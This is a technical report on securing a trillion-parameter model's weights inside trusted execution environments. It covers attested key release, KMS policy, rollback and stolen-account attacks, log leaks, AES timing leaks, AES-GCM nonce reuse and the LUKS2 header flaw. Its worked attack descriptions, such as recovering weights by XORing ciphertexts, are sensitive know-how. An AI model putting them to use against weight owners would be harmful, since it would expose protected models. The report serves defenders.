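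The shortage of tools has the most support from other work. Ma and colleagues, in their paper on automated repair, report that most TEE applications they examined on GitHub have no unit tests, the small automatic checks that catch errors. *Open-TEE* (2015) surveyed 11 experienced developers of trusted applications. Seven used hardware tools for debugging, and the complaints included having to load the program onto a device and reboot the device before each run. *Building Trust for Smart Connected Devices* (Koutroumpouchos, Ntantogian and Xenakis, 2021) lists the lack of tools for auditing trusted applications among the main causes of TrustZone vulnerabilities.

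Developers who can't easily attach a debugger are likely to print values to a log, and Niu and colleagues suspect that many of the leaks began as debugging output. Poor tools are a weaker explanation for fixed keys, because an ordinary text search can find them.

Some of these flaws stem from poor documentation, and others from the design of the interfaces. Ma and colleagues point out that SDK documentation describes functions without explaining how to divide a program securely, and that enclave developers have no equivalent of the widely used OWASP guidelines for conventional software. In *GlobalConfusion*, Busch, Mao and Payer examined the standard programming interface for trusted applications, which lets developers choose whether to check the type of incoming data. Omitting the check can create critical bugs. Making the check mandatory would help more than improving the documentation.

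Excess trust in the hardware is a plausible explanation, though it has the least evidence. A developer who believes that nobody can look inside an enclave might well put a key there. But developers make the same mistakes in software that does not use enclaves. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) cites a study in which 10,327 of 11,748 Android apps (88%) misused at least one cryptographic function. The 88% is not comparable with the 25.3%, because the two studies looked for different things in different ways. The paper also found that code written by language models repeats familiar errors such as fixed keys, so that code still needs review. Testing the explanation would require comparing similar code inside and outside enclaves, which none of these studies did.

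Another cause, interviews suggest, is that developers often put other work ahead of security. Wilde and colleagues interviewed 12 SGX developers, half of them academics, about making their builds reproducible. Eight said reproducibility had little or no priority in their projects, and only one called it a priority. One developer described struggling with attestation and said teams were still trying to get their software to compile and their frameworks to stabilise. Another had assigned an employee to reproducibility, and the work took five to six weeks.

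The interviews were about reproducible builds, so they are only indirect evidence about fixed keys or missing checks. They suggest that training alone would not be enough, since several developers knew that reproducibility mattered for security and still put it off. Customers gave them little reason to prioritize it. The one developer who treated reproducibility as a condition of release said that customers call it important until they learn what verification involves, and then settle for a checkbox.

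## Keeping keys out of code and logs

The most common flaw that Niu and colleagues counted was a fixed key or IV in the source code, followed by secrets in logs. Either flaw can expose a secret to the host without a hardware attack. For the 2 TB model, the most important secret is the key that decrypts the weights.

### Why the host can read a key in the image

Writing the weight key into the enclave's source code can expose it to the host. The host cannot read the running enclave's memory, but it has the enclave image, the file from which it launches the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that this file is normally unencrypted, so an administrator can copy it and reverse-engineer it with ordinary tools.

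The administrator may not need to understand the program to find the key. If the key sits in the image as plain bytes, a script can try every run of 32 bytes as a key on a small piece of the encrypted weights. A 1 GB image contains about a billion such runs, which a laptop could test in well under an hour. Splitting or scrambling the key makes this harder, but the program has to reassemble the key when it runs, and the administrator has the whole program. Encrypting the image creates the same problem again, because the image's key also has to be kept somewhere.

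A key in the enclave's source code would be visible to others besides the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit that code to check that it doesn't leak secrets, so all the auditors could read the key. So could anyone with access to the code repository or the build server.

A fixed key is also hard to replace. Niu and colleagues found that developers who embedded keys had provided no way to rotate or update them. Because the key is part of the measured software, changing it produces a new image with a new measurement. The developer must approve that image, deploy it on every host, and encrypt all 2 TB again. The old key still decrypts any copy of the old files that somebody kept.

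Moving the key to a configuration file, an environment variable or the launch command is no better if the host supplies them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic instead treat the enclave program as a generic loader that contains no secrets and can run many different models. The loader can safely contain public information, such as the address of the KMS and the certificate that identifies the KMS. The measurement should cover this information so that the host cannot substitute its own.

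### Attested key release, step by step

The enclave therefore starts without the weight key and has to fetch it over a network that the host controls. It can't log in to the KMS with a password, because a password in the image would be as exposed as the key. It uses its attestation instead:

1. The enclave generates a temporary key pair. The private key stays in protected memory.
2. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the KMS. The host's proxy program carries the traffic, and the KMS sends a nonce.
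3. The enclave obtains its attestation report, which also covers the nonce and the temporary public key.
4. The KMS checks the signature, the nonce and the measurement. If any of them is wrong, it sends no key.
5. The KMS encrypts the weight key to the public key in the report and returns the result.
6. The enclave opens the reply with its private key and decrypts the weights. It should then erase both keys from memory.

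The public key has to be inside the signed report. If it were sent separately, the host could start a genuine enclave, take its valid report and send it to the KMS with the host's own public key. The KMS would then encrypt the weight key with that public key, and the host could decrypt it. When the public key is inside the report, replacing it invalidates the signature.

The temporary private key must also be unpredictable, or the host could record the KMS's reply and decrypt it by guessing the key. Niu and colleagues report that many projects with their own cryptographic code left out secure random number generation.

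Most systems use envelope encryption, which involves two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which never leaves the KMS, encrypts ("wraps") the data key. The wrapped data key can be stored next to the weights on the host's disks because only the KMS can unwrap it. At step 4, the enclave sends the wrapped data key along with its report. The KMS unwraps the data key, then encrypts it to the temporary public key.

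With this arrangement, the KMS handles only a few dozen bytes and never the 2 TB of weights. The owner can also replace the wrapping key by rewrapping the 32-byte data key, without re-encrypting the weights. This doesn't help if the data key has already leaked, in which case the owner has to re-encrypt the weights under a new data key.

The harm from a leak depends on which key the enclave receives. Red Hat and the open-source project Tinfoil are working on a design that ships the weights as an encrypted container image, the standard package for cloud software. After attestation, the model provider sends the enclave the private key that opens the image. If the same private key opens the images of several models, a leak from one enclave would expose all of them. Keeping a wrapping key in the KMS avoids this problem because each enclave receives only the data key for its own model.

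### Who can decrypt the weights under each arrangement

Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that with a key management service (KMS), a party needs permission under the KMS policy to decrypt the weights, and no longer needs to know the key. Whoever controls the policy therefore controls who can decrypt the weights. The two organizations compare three places to run the KMS, each of which gives that control to a different group.

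| Location of the KMS | Who can decrypt, apart from the approved enclave | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's service, in the model owner's account | The provider, the owner's staff who can edit the policy, and anyone who takes over their accounts | The owner has to trust the provider |
| The model owner's own machine | The machine's administrators, anyone who breaks into it, and a second cloud provider if the machine is rented | The owner has to build a secure KMS and check attestations correctly |
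| Inside the enclave | Nobody, unless the enclave has a flaw | The key disappears if the enclave stops and has no safe storage |

The cloud provider's service is the most convenient, since some of these services can already check an enclave's attestation.

If the KMS runs on the owner's machine, a thief who takes over the cloud account must also break into a second system with separate administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this setup eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, but that seems too strong, because a self-built KMS also has a list of approved measurements and somebody who can change it. Building a KMS is difficult, and a team that has never done it could easily end up less secure than it was with the cloud provider's.

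In the third arrangement, the key never leaves the enclave, so no administrator can release it. But if the model runs on many machines, the enclave holding the key has to pass it to the others, which again requires a release policy. If that policy is part of the measured code, nobody can edit it unnoticed, but every legitimate change requires a new enclave, and the old one must already contain a rule for passing the key to the new one.

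When a model runs on a customer's premises, NVIDIA denies the model keys to the customer, the platform operator and the application developer. The supplier of the confidential-computing software doesn't get them either, unless it explicitly runs the key-release service. The developer of a chat program built on the model has no use for the weight key, so the key should not appear in the program's settings.

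### A stolen administrator account

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack on a model owner who uses Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS). In the running example, the owner keeps the encrypted weights in an S3 bucket (Amazon's file storage), and the KMS policy allows only the attested enclave to decrypt the data key. A thief then takes over the owner's AWS administrator account, perhaps with a phishing email or a leaked access token.

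The thief finds the bucket and copies the 2 TB, which takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The thief can also see in the account which KMS key protects the files. The thief adds one rule to the policy, giving the stolen account permission to decrypt, and sends the wrapped data key to the KMS. The KMS returns the data key, and the thief can then delete the rule and decrypt the weights on any computer.

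This theft bypasses the enclave, so it would succeed even if the enclave's isolation and attestation were perfect. An insider with the same account could also steal the weights. Someone with only the right to edit the KMS policy could too, if they could also get the encrypted files.

The owner can make the attack harder by preventing people who can edit the policy from reading the bucket, and by requiring a second person to approve each edit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the KMS to decrypt weights. The log must be kept where the administrator cannot delete it. An alert on the policy edit is more useful than one on the decryption, because by the time the decryption shows up in a log, the thief already has the key.

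For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. This suits the running example because the enclave needs the key only at startup and may then run for months. Between startups, a thief with a stolen account can't call the KMS unless the account can also turn it back on. After a crash, though, the model stays down until someone brings the KMS online.

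### Why a retired enclave must lose its access

Policies also become dangerous when nobody updates them. For example, version 1 of the inference server might have a memory error that lets the host run its own code inside the enclave. The developer might fix it in version 2, approve the new measurement and move the service over, but leave the measurement of version 1 in the KMS policy.

The hosting company still has the old image. It launches version 1 on genuine hardware, and the enclave produces a valid report with a fresh nonce and an approved measurement, so the KMS releases the data key. The host then exploits the old error and takes the key or the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a BYOVE attack, for "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". A security patch doesn't protect the weights until the developer has also removed the old version from the policy.

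A large service usually updates its machines in stages, so the key management service has to accept both the old and new versions until the update is finished. If the old version has a serious flaw, the developer should keep that period short, or block the old version at once and accept an outage.

Removing a measurement also stops only future key releases. An enclave that already has the key keeps running, and the developer can't force the host to shut it down. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) therefore treats a key release as a renewable lease, which expires when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. The lease limits how long an uncompromised enclave can use the weights, but it can't recover anything from an enclave the host has already broken into, because the attacker can ignore the expiry.

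Leases also require the KMS to be online at every renewal, which conflicts with the advice to keep it offline most of the time. A developer has to decide whether a stolen administrator account or an outdated enclave is the greater danger. If the model runs in the developer's own cloud account, the stolen account is probably the greater danger. Leases are likely to be more useful on a customer's premises, where the developer can't switch off old machines.

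Some customers have no network connection. Microsoft warns that disconnected sites cannot rely on live policy updates or revocation and have to verify and enforce the rules locally. A developer who sends the 2 TB model to such a site can give the enclave an expiry date, but the enclave then needs a clock that the customer cannot set back. If someone finds a flaw, the developer cannot withdraw access before that date.

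### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for many of these rules. It covers a model builder's weights when they run on infrastructure the customer controls. The release is a developer preview with a Python software kit and 91 test cases, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

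The manifest is a file that identifies a particular set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them, including the approved measurements of the serving software and the required hardware evidence. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The model's builder and a custodian both sign these conditions. The custodian runs the key-release service, which the specification calls a key broker.

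The broker releases the key by the steps described above, but it also checks whether anyone has revoked the approval and, where the policy requires it, checks the GPU's evidence. The enclave must then renew its authorization at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving and wipe the key. A real server would also have to clear the decrypted weights from memory, because they can be used without the key.

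The broker must be configured in advance to trust a specific manifest. Otherwise a host could write a manifest that approves its own software and attach valid signatures from keys it made itself. In OPAQUE's example, the broker stores the identity of the approved manifest and rejects others.

The public demonstration tests only the broker's decision logic. It runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key, and does not load weights or start an enclave. When Siddique ran it, the broker released the key for an approved measurement and refused when the measurement was changed. The 91 test cases also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence.

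OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two commercial clouds. These runs are better evidence that the protocol works on real chips, but a developer would still need to test it on the machines it plans to use. As Pogorelec notes, the broker also cannot tell a genuine signature from one made with a key an attacker has extracted from the hardware.

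The manifest doesn't specify who should be the custodian. As with any KMS, a builder worried about the customer should run the broker itself or put it in an enclave. Someone also has to review the software that the policy approves because, as Siddique warns, approval doesn't remove a program's ability to export the weights.

### Secrets in logs, crash dumps and error messages

Even after a key is released correctly, the enclave can leak it in its output. Niu and colleagues found an example in *comcast_crypto_gp_ta*, a trusted application for ARM TrustZone. One line of its code prints a cryptographic key to the debug output, and the next prints the result of a hash calculation. The operating system outside the TEE can read both.

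The printed key can also stay in the system logs after the enclave program has ended. In a confidential virtual machine, console messages usually pass through a virtual device that the hypervisor provides, so they are immediately readable on the host. Many companies forward their logs to a central service, where support staff and contractors may be able to search them for months.

Developers can remove a print statement once they notice it. Other kinds of output are easier to miss because nobody wrote a line of code to print the secret:

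- **Crash dumps.** When a program fails, the operating system may save its memory to a file for debugging. For the inference server, that file could contain the data key and pieces of the plain weights. If it lands on an unencrypted disk, the host can read it, and the host may be able to cause the crash by sending malformed data.
- **Error messages.** Some libraries print the arguments of a function that failed. If the function was the one that decrypts the weights, the data key may be among them. A web server in debug mode may even send such details to the user.
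- **Metrics.** Counts of requests and GPU temperatures are harmless enough. But most monitoring systems also accept text labels, and a developer who labels each measurement with the server's full settings could publish an access token every few seconds.

Erasing keys after use reduces what a crash dump can reveal. Niu and colleagues criticise the hand-written encryption code in the router firmware AsusWRT Merlin for leaving temporary data in memory. The code implements AES, which expands its key into a series of round keys, and the first round key in this code is a copy of the original key. A memory dump could therefore contain the key even if the program had erased the variable that first held it.

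Deciding which messages may leave the enclave is safer than searching the output for secrets. A filter that looks for a key in hexadecimal will miss the same key in Base64, another way of writing bytes as text. The inference server could instead have a fixed list of the messages and fields it may send. NVIDIA recommends that the parties agree beforehand on logging rules, network paths and the key-release policy. The production image should have crash dumps turned off, and the measurement should cover the logging level, or the host could turn debug messages back on.

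A simple test can catch many of the remaining leaks. The developer gives the server a known dummy key, starts the server, sends it bad requests and makes it crash. A script then searches all the logs, dumps, metrics and replies for the key in each common encoding. This test would have found the leak in *comcast_crypto_gp_ta*, but it won't find leaks that appear only under rare conditions.

### What limits on outgoing traffic protect

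Many developers also limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. The table shows the effect of a limit of 1 MB per second on the trillion-parameter model.

| What the thief sends out | Size | Time at 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 2 TB | 23 days |
| Plain weights, compressed to 4 bits each | 500 GB | 5.8 days |
| The data key | 32 bytes | 0.00003 seconds |

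The first theft takes two million seconds (about 23 days), so a security team should have time to notice the constant stream of data and stop it. The data key is only 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so it fits in one line of a log, and anyone who has it can decrypt any copy of the files encrypted with it.

The limit is therefore useful against a thief who can reach the plain weights but not the encrypted ones, such as an outside attacker who has broken into the inference server in the developer's own cloud account. Even if this attacker finds the data key, copying the encrypted weights from their storage bucket takes another 23 days if the same limit applies there. Many developers would probably forget to limit the bucket, since the files are encrypted. Microsoft recommends tying credentials to the approved software and to narrow tasks, so that someone who steals one cannot use it to download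 everything.

A limit offers much less protection on a hosting company's or customer's machine, where the host needs only the key and can lift any limit set on its own network equipment. With Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, for example, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the proxy program's list of permitted services may be too permissive or out of date, but the host's administrators could also change the list themselves. They can switch off a limit inside the enclave only if they find a flaw that lets them run code there.

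The theft of encrypted weights is a serious incident even when the key is safe, because thieves can store the files until the KMS is compromised or the encryption breaks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this as "harvest now, decrypt later". They also advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same KMS key. If each customer's copy has its own data key and wrapping key, a key leaked at one site cannot decrypt files stolen from another.

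If a copy of the encrypted weights is stolen but its data key hasn't leaked, the owner can encrypt the weights again under a new data key, move every enclave to the new files, and then destroy the old data key and every wrapped copy of it. If the thief also took a wrapped copy of the key, and the KMS or its backups might still unwrap it, the owner has to destroy the old wrapping key as well. A later break-in at the KMS would then not help the thief, who would have to break the encryption itself.

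## Encrypting the weights with standard cryptography

Once the right enclave has received the data key, the safety of the encrypted weights depends on how the developer's software uses the key. Niu and colleagues found reimplemented cryptography in 32.4% of projects. This is often called custom cryptography, a term that covers three practices with very different risks.

Some developers write their own implementation of a standard cipher from its published description. They can check its output against official test values, so errors that change the output are easy to find. But the code can pass these tests and still leak the key through its timing or leave copies of it in memory.

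Other developers port an audited library into the enclave, which keeps code that experts have already examined. The risks are in the parts that relied on the operating system, such as random number generation, and in missed updates. Maxul (2018), in *SGX AES 256 Support*, moved one algorithm from the libsodium library into SGX and sensibly used the processor's own instruction to generate random numbers. But Maxul last updated the code in July 2020, so anyone who adopts it has to track libsodium's later fixes. Niu and colleagues also found thin wrappers around untrusted libraries, which can expose to the host the data that the enclave should protect.

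Inventing a scheme is the riskiest of these practices, because few people outside the project will have tried to break it. Invented schemes include new ciphers, new ways of combining standard ones, and new ways of disguising weights before sending them to an untrusted GPU.

A maintained library with AES-GCM is enough to encrypt the 2 TB model if the developer uses it correctly. AES-GCM is a standard encryption method that hides data and detects changes to it.

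### A correct cipher that can leak its key

AES, the cipher inside AES-GCM, scrambles data in 16-byte blocks over several rounds, each with its own round key. Niu and colleagues examined the code that derives these keys in `ta_sec_key`, a trusted application in the AsusWRT Merlin router firmware. The code, which produces correct output, copies the 16-byte key into an array and then computes 40 more four-byte words from earlier ones. For every fourth word, it replaces each byte with an entry from a 256-byte table called the S-box.

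The weakness is that a secret byte determines which table entry the processor reads. Processors usually fetch memory into their caches in lines of 64 bytes, so the table takes up about four lines. Someone who can tell which line the processor read learns roughly 2 of the byte's 8 bits. Real measurements are noisy, but the code makes 40 such lookups, so a perfect observer could learn up to 80 bits of information about a 128-bit key. That would leave about 2^48 possible keys, few enough to search.

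Constant-time code avoids this leak by running the same instructions and reading the same memory addresses for every key, so its timing does not depend on the key. Many processors also have AES instructions that need no table in memory, and established libraries use them.

Timing attacks on AES can work from another computer. A comment on AES-GCM guidance from the US standards agency NIST, published in *Public Comments on SP 800-38D* (2021), cites an attack in which the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein extracted a complete AES key from a server on a different machine. A hostile host can measure far more precisely than a remote attacker can. It chooses the processor core on which the enclave runs, can keep other programs off that core, and can run its own measuring program on hardware that shares a cache with it. It can also interrupt the enclave, or restart it hundreds of times to average out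 the noise, because the inference server loads and expands the data key again at each restart.

Erasing the original key would not be enough, because the router code leaves every round key in memory, and anyone with one complete round key can run the AES-128 key expansion backwards to recover the original.

### Why a nonce must never repeat

AES-GCM encrypts data with a keystream, a long run of bytes that look random. It joins the nonce (or IV), normally 96 bits long, to a 32-bit counter and encrypts the combined block with AES to produce 16 bytes of keystream, then increments the counter to produce the next 16. It combines the keystream with the plaintext by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. XORing the ciphertext with the same keystream restores the plaintext.

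The keystream depends only on the key and the nonce. If a developer uses both twice, two plaintexts P₁ and P₂ meet the same keystream K, which cancels out when somebody XORs the ciphertexts:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

With one byte from each of two models, written in hexadecimal, the calculation looks like this:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | XOR of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte of the weights | 3C | 3D | 01 |
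| Keystream | A7 | A7 | 00 |
| Ciphertext | 9B | 9A | 01 |

The host can read only the bottom row. This is enough to determine that the two bytes of weights differ only in their last bit, but not yet enough to determine either byte.

Suppose model 1 is a public open-weight model and model 2 is the developer's private fine-tune of it. The developer encrypts both with the same script, key and nonce, and stores the ciphertexts on the host. The host downloads the public model and finds the byte 3C. It computes 9B ⊕ 3C = A7, which is the keystream byte, and then 9A ⊕ A7 = 3D, which is the private weight. A short program can do the same for the whole file. The host recovers the fine-tune without contacting the KMS, starting the enclave or learning the key.

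A single model can be exposed in the same way. If the developer splits it into segments and encrypts each one with an all-zero nonce, all the segments share one keystream. An attacker who can predict part of one segment, such as a file header or a public vocabulary list, can then recover the bytes at the same positions in all the others.

BI-SGX, a project for analysing biological data in SGX enclaves, sets its AES-GCM nonce to all zeros. Niu and colleagues suspect that its developer misunderstood the requirement or reused a template for convenience. A template is plausible because hello31337's *BI-SGX* describes the project's framework as heavily based on an Intel sample program. A constant nonce is safe if each key encrypts only one message. Intel's SGX sealing function, which encrypts data for storage outside the enclave, uses an all-zero nonce safely because it derives a fresh key for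 every call, but code that copies the nonce and reuses a key is insecure.

Using an official function instead of a hand-written one doesn't prevent this mistake. The AES-GCM function in Intel's development kit takes the nonce from its caller, as the source file *sgx_aes_gcm.cpp* shows.

### How a repeat defeats tamper detection

AES-GCM also produces an authentication tag, a short value that the enclave recomputes to check that nobody has changed the ciphertext. To compute the tag, AES-GCM uses the ciphertext blocks as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at a secret number H, which depends only on the key. It then masks the result by XORing it with a value that depends on the key and the nonce.

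If two messages share a key and nonce, they also share the mask. XORing their tags cancels the mask and leaves an equation in which H is the only unknown. The specification, NIST's *SP 800-38D* (2007), therefore requires unique nonces. NIST warns that if a nonce repeats, an attacker can probably work out H and then compute valid tags for altered ciphertexts.

In the example above, the host could change the ciphertext byte 9A to 9B. The enclave would decrypt it to 3C instead of 3D, and the forged tag would pass. The host could also replace the entire fine-tune with its own weights, or supply a malformed file that exploits an error in the enclave's loading code. Such a file could expose other secrets in the enclave, including weights that the developer encrypted correctly under another key.

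### How a host can force a repeat

In *Trust Dies in Darkness*, Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool found a serious case of nonce reuse in the trusted application that protects cryptographic keys on Samsung phones. The application encrypts each key with AES-GCM and gives the result to Android for storage. On the Galaxy S9, Android could choose the nonce, and the encryption key depended only on values that Android could supply or keep constant. An attacker who controlled Android could take an encrypted key, import a known key so that it was encrypted with the same encryption key and nonce, and XOR the two ciphertexts with the known key to recover the first.

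Samsung's later phones mixed a random number into each encryption key, which should have stopped the attack. But they still contained code for an older format without the random number, and an attacker could request that format. Shakevsky and colleagues extracted keys from the S9, S10 and S21, and estimated that about 100 million devices were affected. Samsung's 2021 patches removed both the option to set the nonce and the old format. The older Galaxy S8 was not vulnerable to the attack because its application ignored any nonce that Android supplied.

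An enclave that encrypts fine-tuned weights for storage on the host can have the same flaw. It should generate its own nonces and refuse requests for older formats.

The host may also be able to cause a nonce to repeat by reporting an error. An AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine encrypts its messages to the processor's security chip with AES-GCM and uses a sequence number as the nonce. Gonda (2022), in *virt/sev-guest*, fixed a flaw in the Linux driver that let the guest send a different request under the same number after the host returned an error. The guest now deletes the key after a failed request. This may leave it unable to use the channel, which is less harmful than leaking a secret.

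### Applying the limits to 2 TB

The 2007 edition of NIST's standard is still in force. In 2024, NIST decided to revise it, but NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) states that no draft existed as of June. The planned changes include dropping authentication tags shorter than 96 bits.

The standard allows at most 2^39 − 256 bits of plaintext in one call to AES-GCM, which is 32 bytes less than 64 GiB. Beyond that, the 32-bit counter would run out and the keystream would start to repeat. The 2 TB of weights therefore need at least 30 segments, each with its own nonce and tag.

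Smaller segments are more practical because the enclave should not use decrypted data until it has checked the tag, and it needs the whole segment to do that. Segments of 1 GiB would divide the weights into 1,863 pieces. If the enclave loads them one by one, it never has more than 1 GiB of weights waiting to be checked.

Long segments also make short tags more dangerous. NIST describes a forgery that succeeds with probability about n/2^t, where n is the number of 16-byte blocks and t is the tag's length in bits. For a segment of nearly 64 GiB, n is about 2^32. A 128-bit tag keeps the chance at about 1 in 2^96, but a 32-bit tag would be useless.

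If the nonces are random, a second limit applies: the software may call the encryption function at most 2^32 times (about 4.3 billion) with one key, counting every machine that uses that key. This keeps the chance of accidentally repeating a nonce below 1 in 2^32. If the developer encrypts the weights in 4 KiB blocks, so that the server can read small pieces separately, one copy of the model takes about 488 million calls. The developer would then pass the limit while encrypting the ninth customer copy or the ninth version of the model. With 1 GiB segments, the same key would last for more than two million encryptions of the model.

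Participants at two workshops called this limit a significant problem, according to NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025). One proposed remedy is to derive fresh pairs of keys and nonces, as XAES-256-GCM does. NIST is also considering a version of GCM with larger blocks.

A developer can avoid the limit today by using a counter for the nonce. NIST suggests using 32 bits of the nonce to identify the device and 64 bits to count its encryption calls. Two build servers that share a key must have different device numbers, or both will start from the same nonce. The counter must also not go back to an earlier value after a power failure. An enclave can't rely on a counter saved to the host's disk, because the host can return an old copy of the file.

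The simplest arrangement for weights is to generate a new data key each time the model is encrypted and use the segment number as the nonce. If the job crashes halfway, the developer should discard the key and start again with a new one. Restarting with the same key could encrypt a changed file under nonces that the first attempt already used.

AES-GCM-SIV, a related method, is safer when a nonce repeats, because the repetition reveals little more than whether two messages were identical. Gueron (2018), in *draft-irtf-cfrg-gcmsiv*, reports that it decrypts within 5% of the speed of AES-GCM and encrypts at about two-thirds of the speed. A developer encrypts the weights once and decrypts them at every startup, so the slower encryption hardly matters. Shakevsky and colleagues recommend it for key storage too. It still needs limits on use, and repeated nonces are still a bug.

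### Binding the segments together

A tag shows that a segment is intact, but not that it belongs in a particular place. If each file carries its own nonce and the loader accepts whatever nonce it finds there, the host can swap two segments, leave out the last one, or supply segment 7 from last month's version if the key is the same. Every tag would still pass. Many layers of a language model have the same shape, so the server might start normally and run a model that the developer never tested.

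AES-GCM has an input for preventing this, called additional authenticated data. The tag covers this data, but AES-GCM does not encrypt it. For each segment, the data could be a label containing the model's name, the version, the segment number and the total number of segments, for example "version 12, segment 7 of 1,863". The enclave must work out the expected label itself. If it copies the label supplied with the segment, the host can still reorder the segments, because each label will match its own segment.

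The developer can also sign a manifest that lists a cryptographic hash of every segment in order. The enclave checks the signature and then compares each segment's hash with the list, which catches a missing file or a mixture of versions.

However, last month's manifest also has a valid signature, so the host can restore the complete old set of files in a rollback attack. Checking the files alone can't detect this, because they were all genuine when the developer made them. The enclave has to get the current version number from a source that the host can't roll back.

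The KMS can do this well by sending the hash of the current manifest with the data key, inside the same encrypted reply. If each version has its own data key, the KMS can also stop releasing old keys. A developer who rarely updates the model could instead put the manifest's hash in the measured enclave image, though each new model would then need a new measurement. At a site without a network connection, the enclave needs a hardware counter that can only go up, and the developer has to check that the customer cannot reset it.

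A rollback can bring back a model that the developer withdrew, perhaps because its safety training was poor. It doesn't reveal the weights by itself, but it threatens their secrecy if the old files include something the encryption depends on, such as a saved nonce counter.

### The LUKS2 disk-encryption flaws

Developers of confidential virtual machines often leave disk encryption to LUKS2, the standard Linux format. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (October 2025) disclosed that eight confidential-computing systems used it in a way that let the host read the disk. The security firm knew of no attacks exploiting the flaw.

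A LUKS2 disk begins with a header that names the cipher for the data. The header also has keyslots, which each hold the disk's volume key, encrypted under a password or token. Nothing authenticates the header, and one of the permitted ciphers is `cipher_null-ecb`, which returns the data unchanged. A host could write a header that selected this cipher and attach the disk to the virtual machine. The guest would open the disk without an error and write its secrets to it unencrypted.

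If the keyslot also used the null cipher, any password would open it, so the host did not need to know anything about the guest's keys. According to Debian's *CVE-2025-58356*, Edgeless Systems' Constellation, one of the affected products, treated a successful opening as proof that the disk was confidential. The host could also put its own files on the disk beforehand. *CVE-2025-59054* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the keys of an encrypted network among the secrets exposed in dstack, a kit for running containers in TEEs.

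Weights that the developer has already encrypted with AES-GCM would stay protected on such a disk. But if the enclave decrypts them and saves a copy there, perhaps to avoid fetching 2 TB again after a restart, the host could read the whole copy while the developer believes that LUKS2 has encrypted it.

LUKS2's developers designed it to protect the disks of PCs and servers at rest, and did not expect an attacker to edit a disk and return it to a running system. The maintainers of cryptsetup, the program that opens these disks, told Trail of Bits that they needed null ciphers for compatibility with older disks. Version 2.8.1 rejects a null cipher in a keyslot if the password is not empty, but still accepts one for the data. A host that has seen a genuine header can keep the keyslot and change only the data cipher, so updating cryptsetup is not a complete fix.

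Trail of Bits advises the guest to copy the header into protected memory first, and to check and use only that copy. If it checked the header on the disk, the host could change it between the check and the use. The guest can then verify the header in one of three ways:

- It can compute a message authentication code (MAC), a tag made with a secret key, over the whole header. Trail of Bits prefers this method because it detects any change.
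- It can check each relevant field, for example that there is one keyslot and that both the keyslot and the data use AES-XTS, the normal disk cipher.
- It can include the header's settings in the attestation, so that the KMS refuses to release the key for an unsafe configuration.

The affected projects chose between the first two:

| Response | Systems |
|---|---|
| MAC over the header | Flashbots tdx-init, Fortanix Salmiac |
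| Check of the header's fields | Edgeless Constellation, Oasis ROFL, dstack, Cosmian VM, Secret Network |
| Feature still in development, with changes to follow | Confidential Containers |

Customers need the patched versions, and the KMS has to reject the old ones.

Even with a sound header, AES-XTS does not detect changes to the data. The host can damage a sector or put back an older copy, and the guest will decrypt whatever it receives. An enclave that keeps weights on a LUKS2 disk should therefore check them against the signed manifest each time it loads them.

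## Checking inputs that cross the enclave boundary

A signed manifest lets an enclave detect a changed weight file, but much of what the enclave reads has no signature. Users send it requests, the operating system answers its calls, and the host passes it addresses and lengths. The enclave's code has to check all of these inputs, because one missing check can expose the decrypted weights even if the hardware and encryption are sound.

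### Why ordinary checks fall short

Programmers usually know to check user input, but they normally trust the operating system. If a program asks the system to read 100 bytes from a file, few programmers would check that the system doesn't report reading 5,000. For an enclave, both the caller and the operating system may be hostile, and replies to the enclave's own requests may be malicious. *Guardian* (Antonino and Wołoszyn, 2021) describes the interface between an enclave and the untrusted code outside it as arguably the enclave's largest attack surface.

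Hardware isolation stops the host from reading the weights directly. But the enclave's code has to be able to read them, and the host may be able to trick that code into reading them on its behalf. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a "confused deputy".

The main study of these errors in SGX is *A Tale of Two Worlds*, from 2019. Jo Van Bulck and colleagues manually reviewed eight open-source runtimes, six of them for SGX. Runtimes are the libraries that carry calls and data across the enclave boundary. The team found 35 flaws in 10 classes, with at least one in every runtime. In a follow-up talk, *Ramming Enclave Gates*, Van Bulck and Alder raised the count to more than 40 flaws in 11 classes.

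The projects have since fixed these flaws by adding the missing checks, but the same kinds of error still appear. In 2025, for example, Liu and colleagues found an unchecked length in a network driver.

Some hostile inputs never appear in the developer's source code. Intel processors have a "direction flag" that determines whether certain instructions move forwards or backwards through memory. Compilers assume it is set to forwards, but Intel's SGX development kit didn't reset the flag on entry to the enclave. A host could set it to backwards before entering the enclave and make the enclave overwrite the memory preceding a buffer. An application developer's only practical defence against such a flaw is to keep the development kit up to date.

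### An unchecked length

The trusted application `ta_sec_key`, whose AES code can leak its key through timing, also fails to validate an input. Niu and colleagues reproduce two lines of its code, neither of which checks the length that the caller supplies. The first uses that length to copy the caller's data into a buffer for a private key, and the second parses the buffer as a key.

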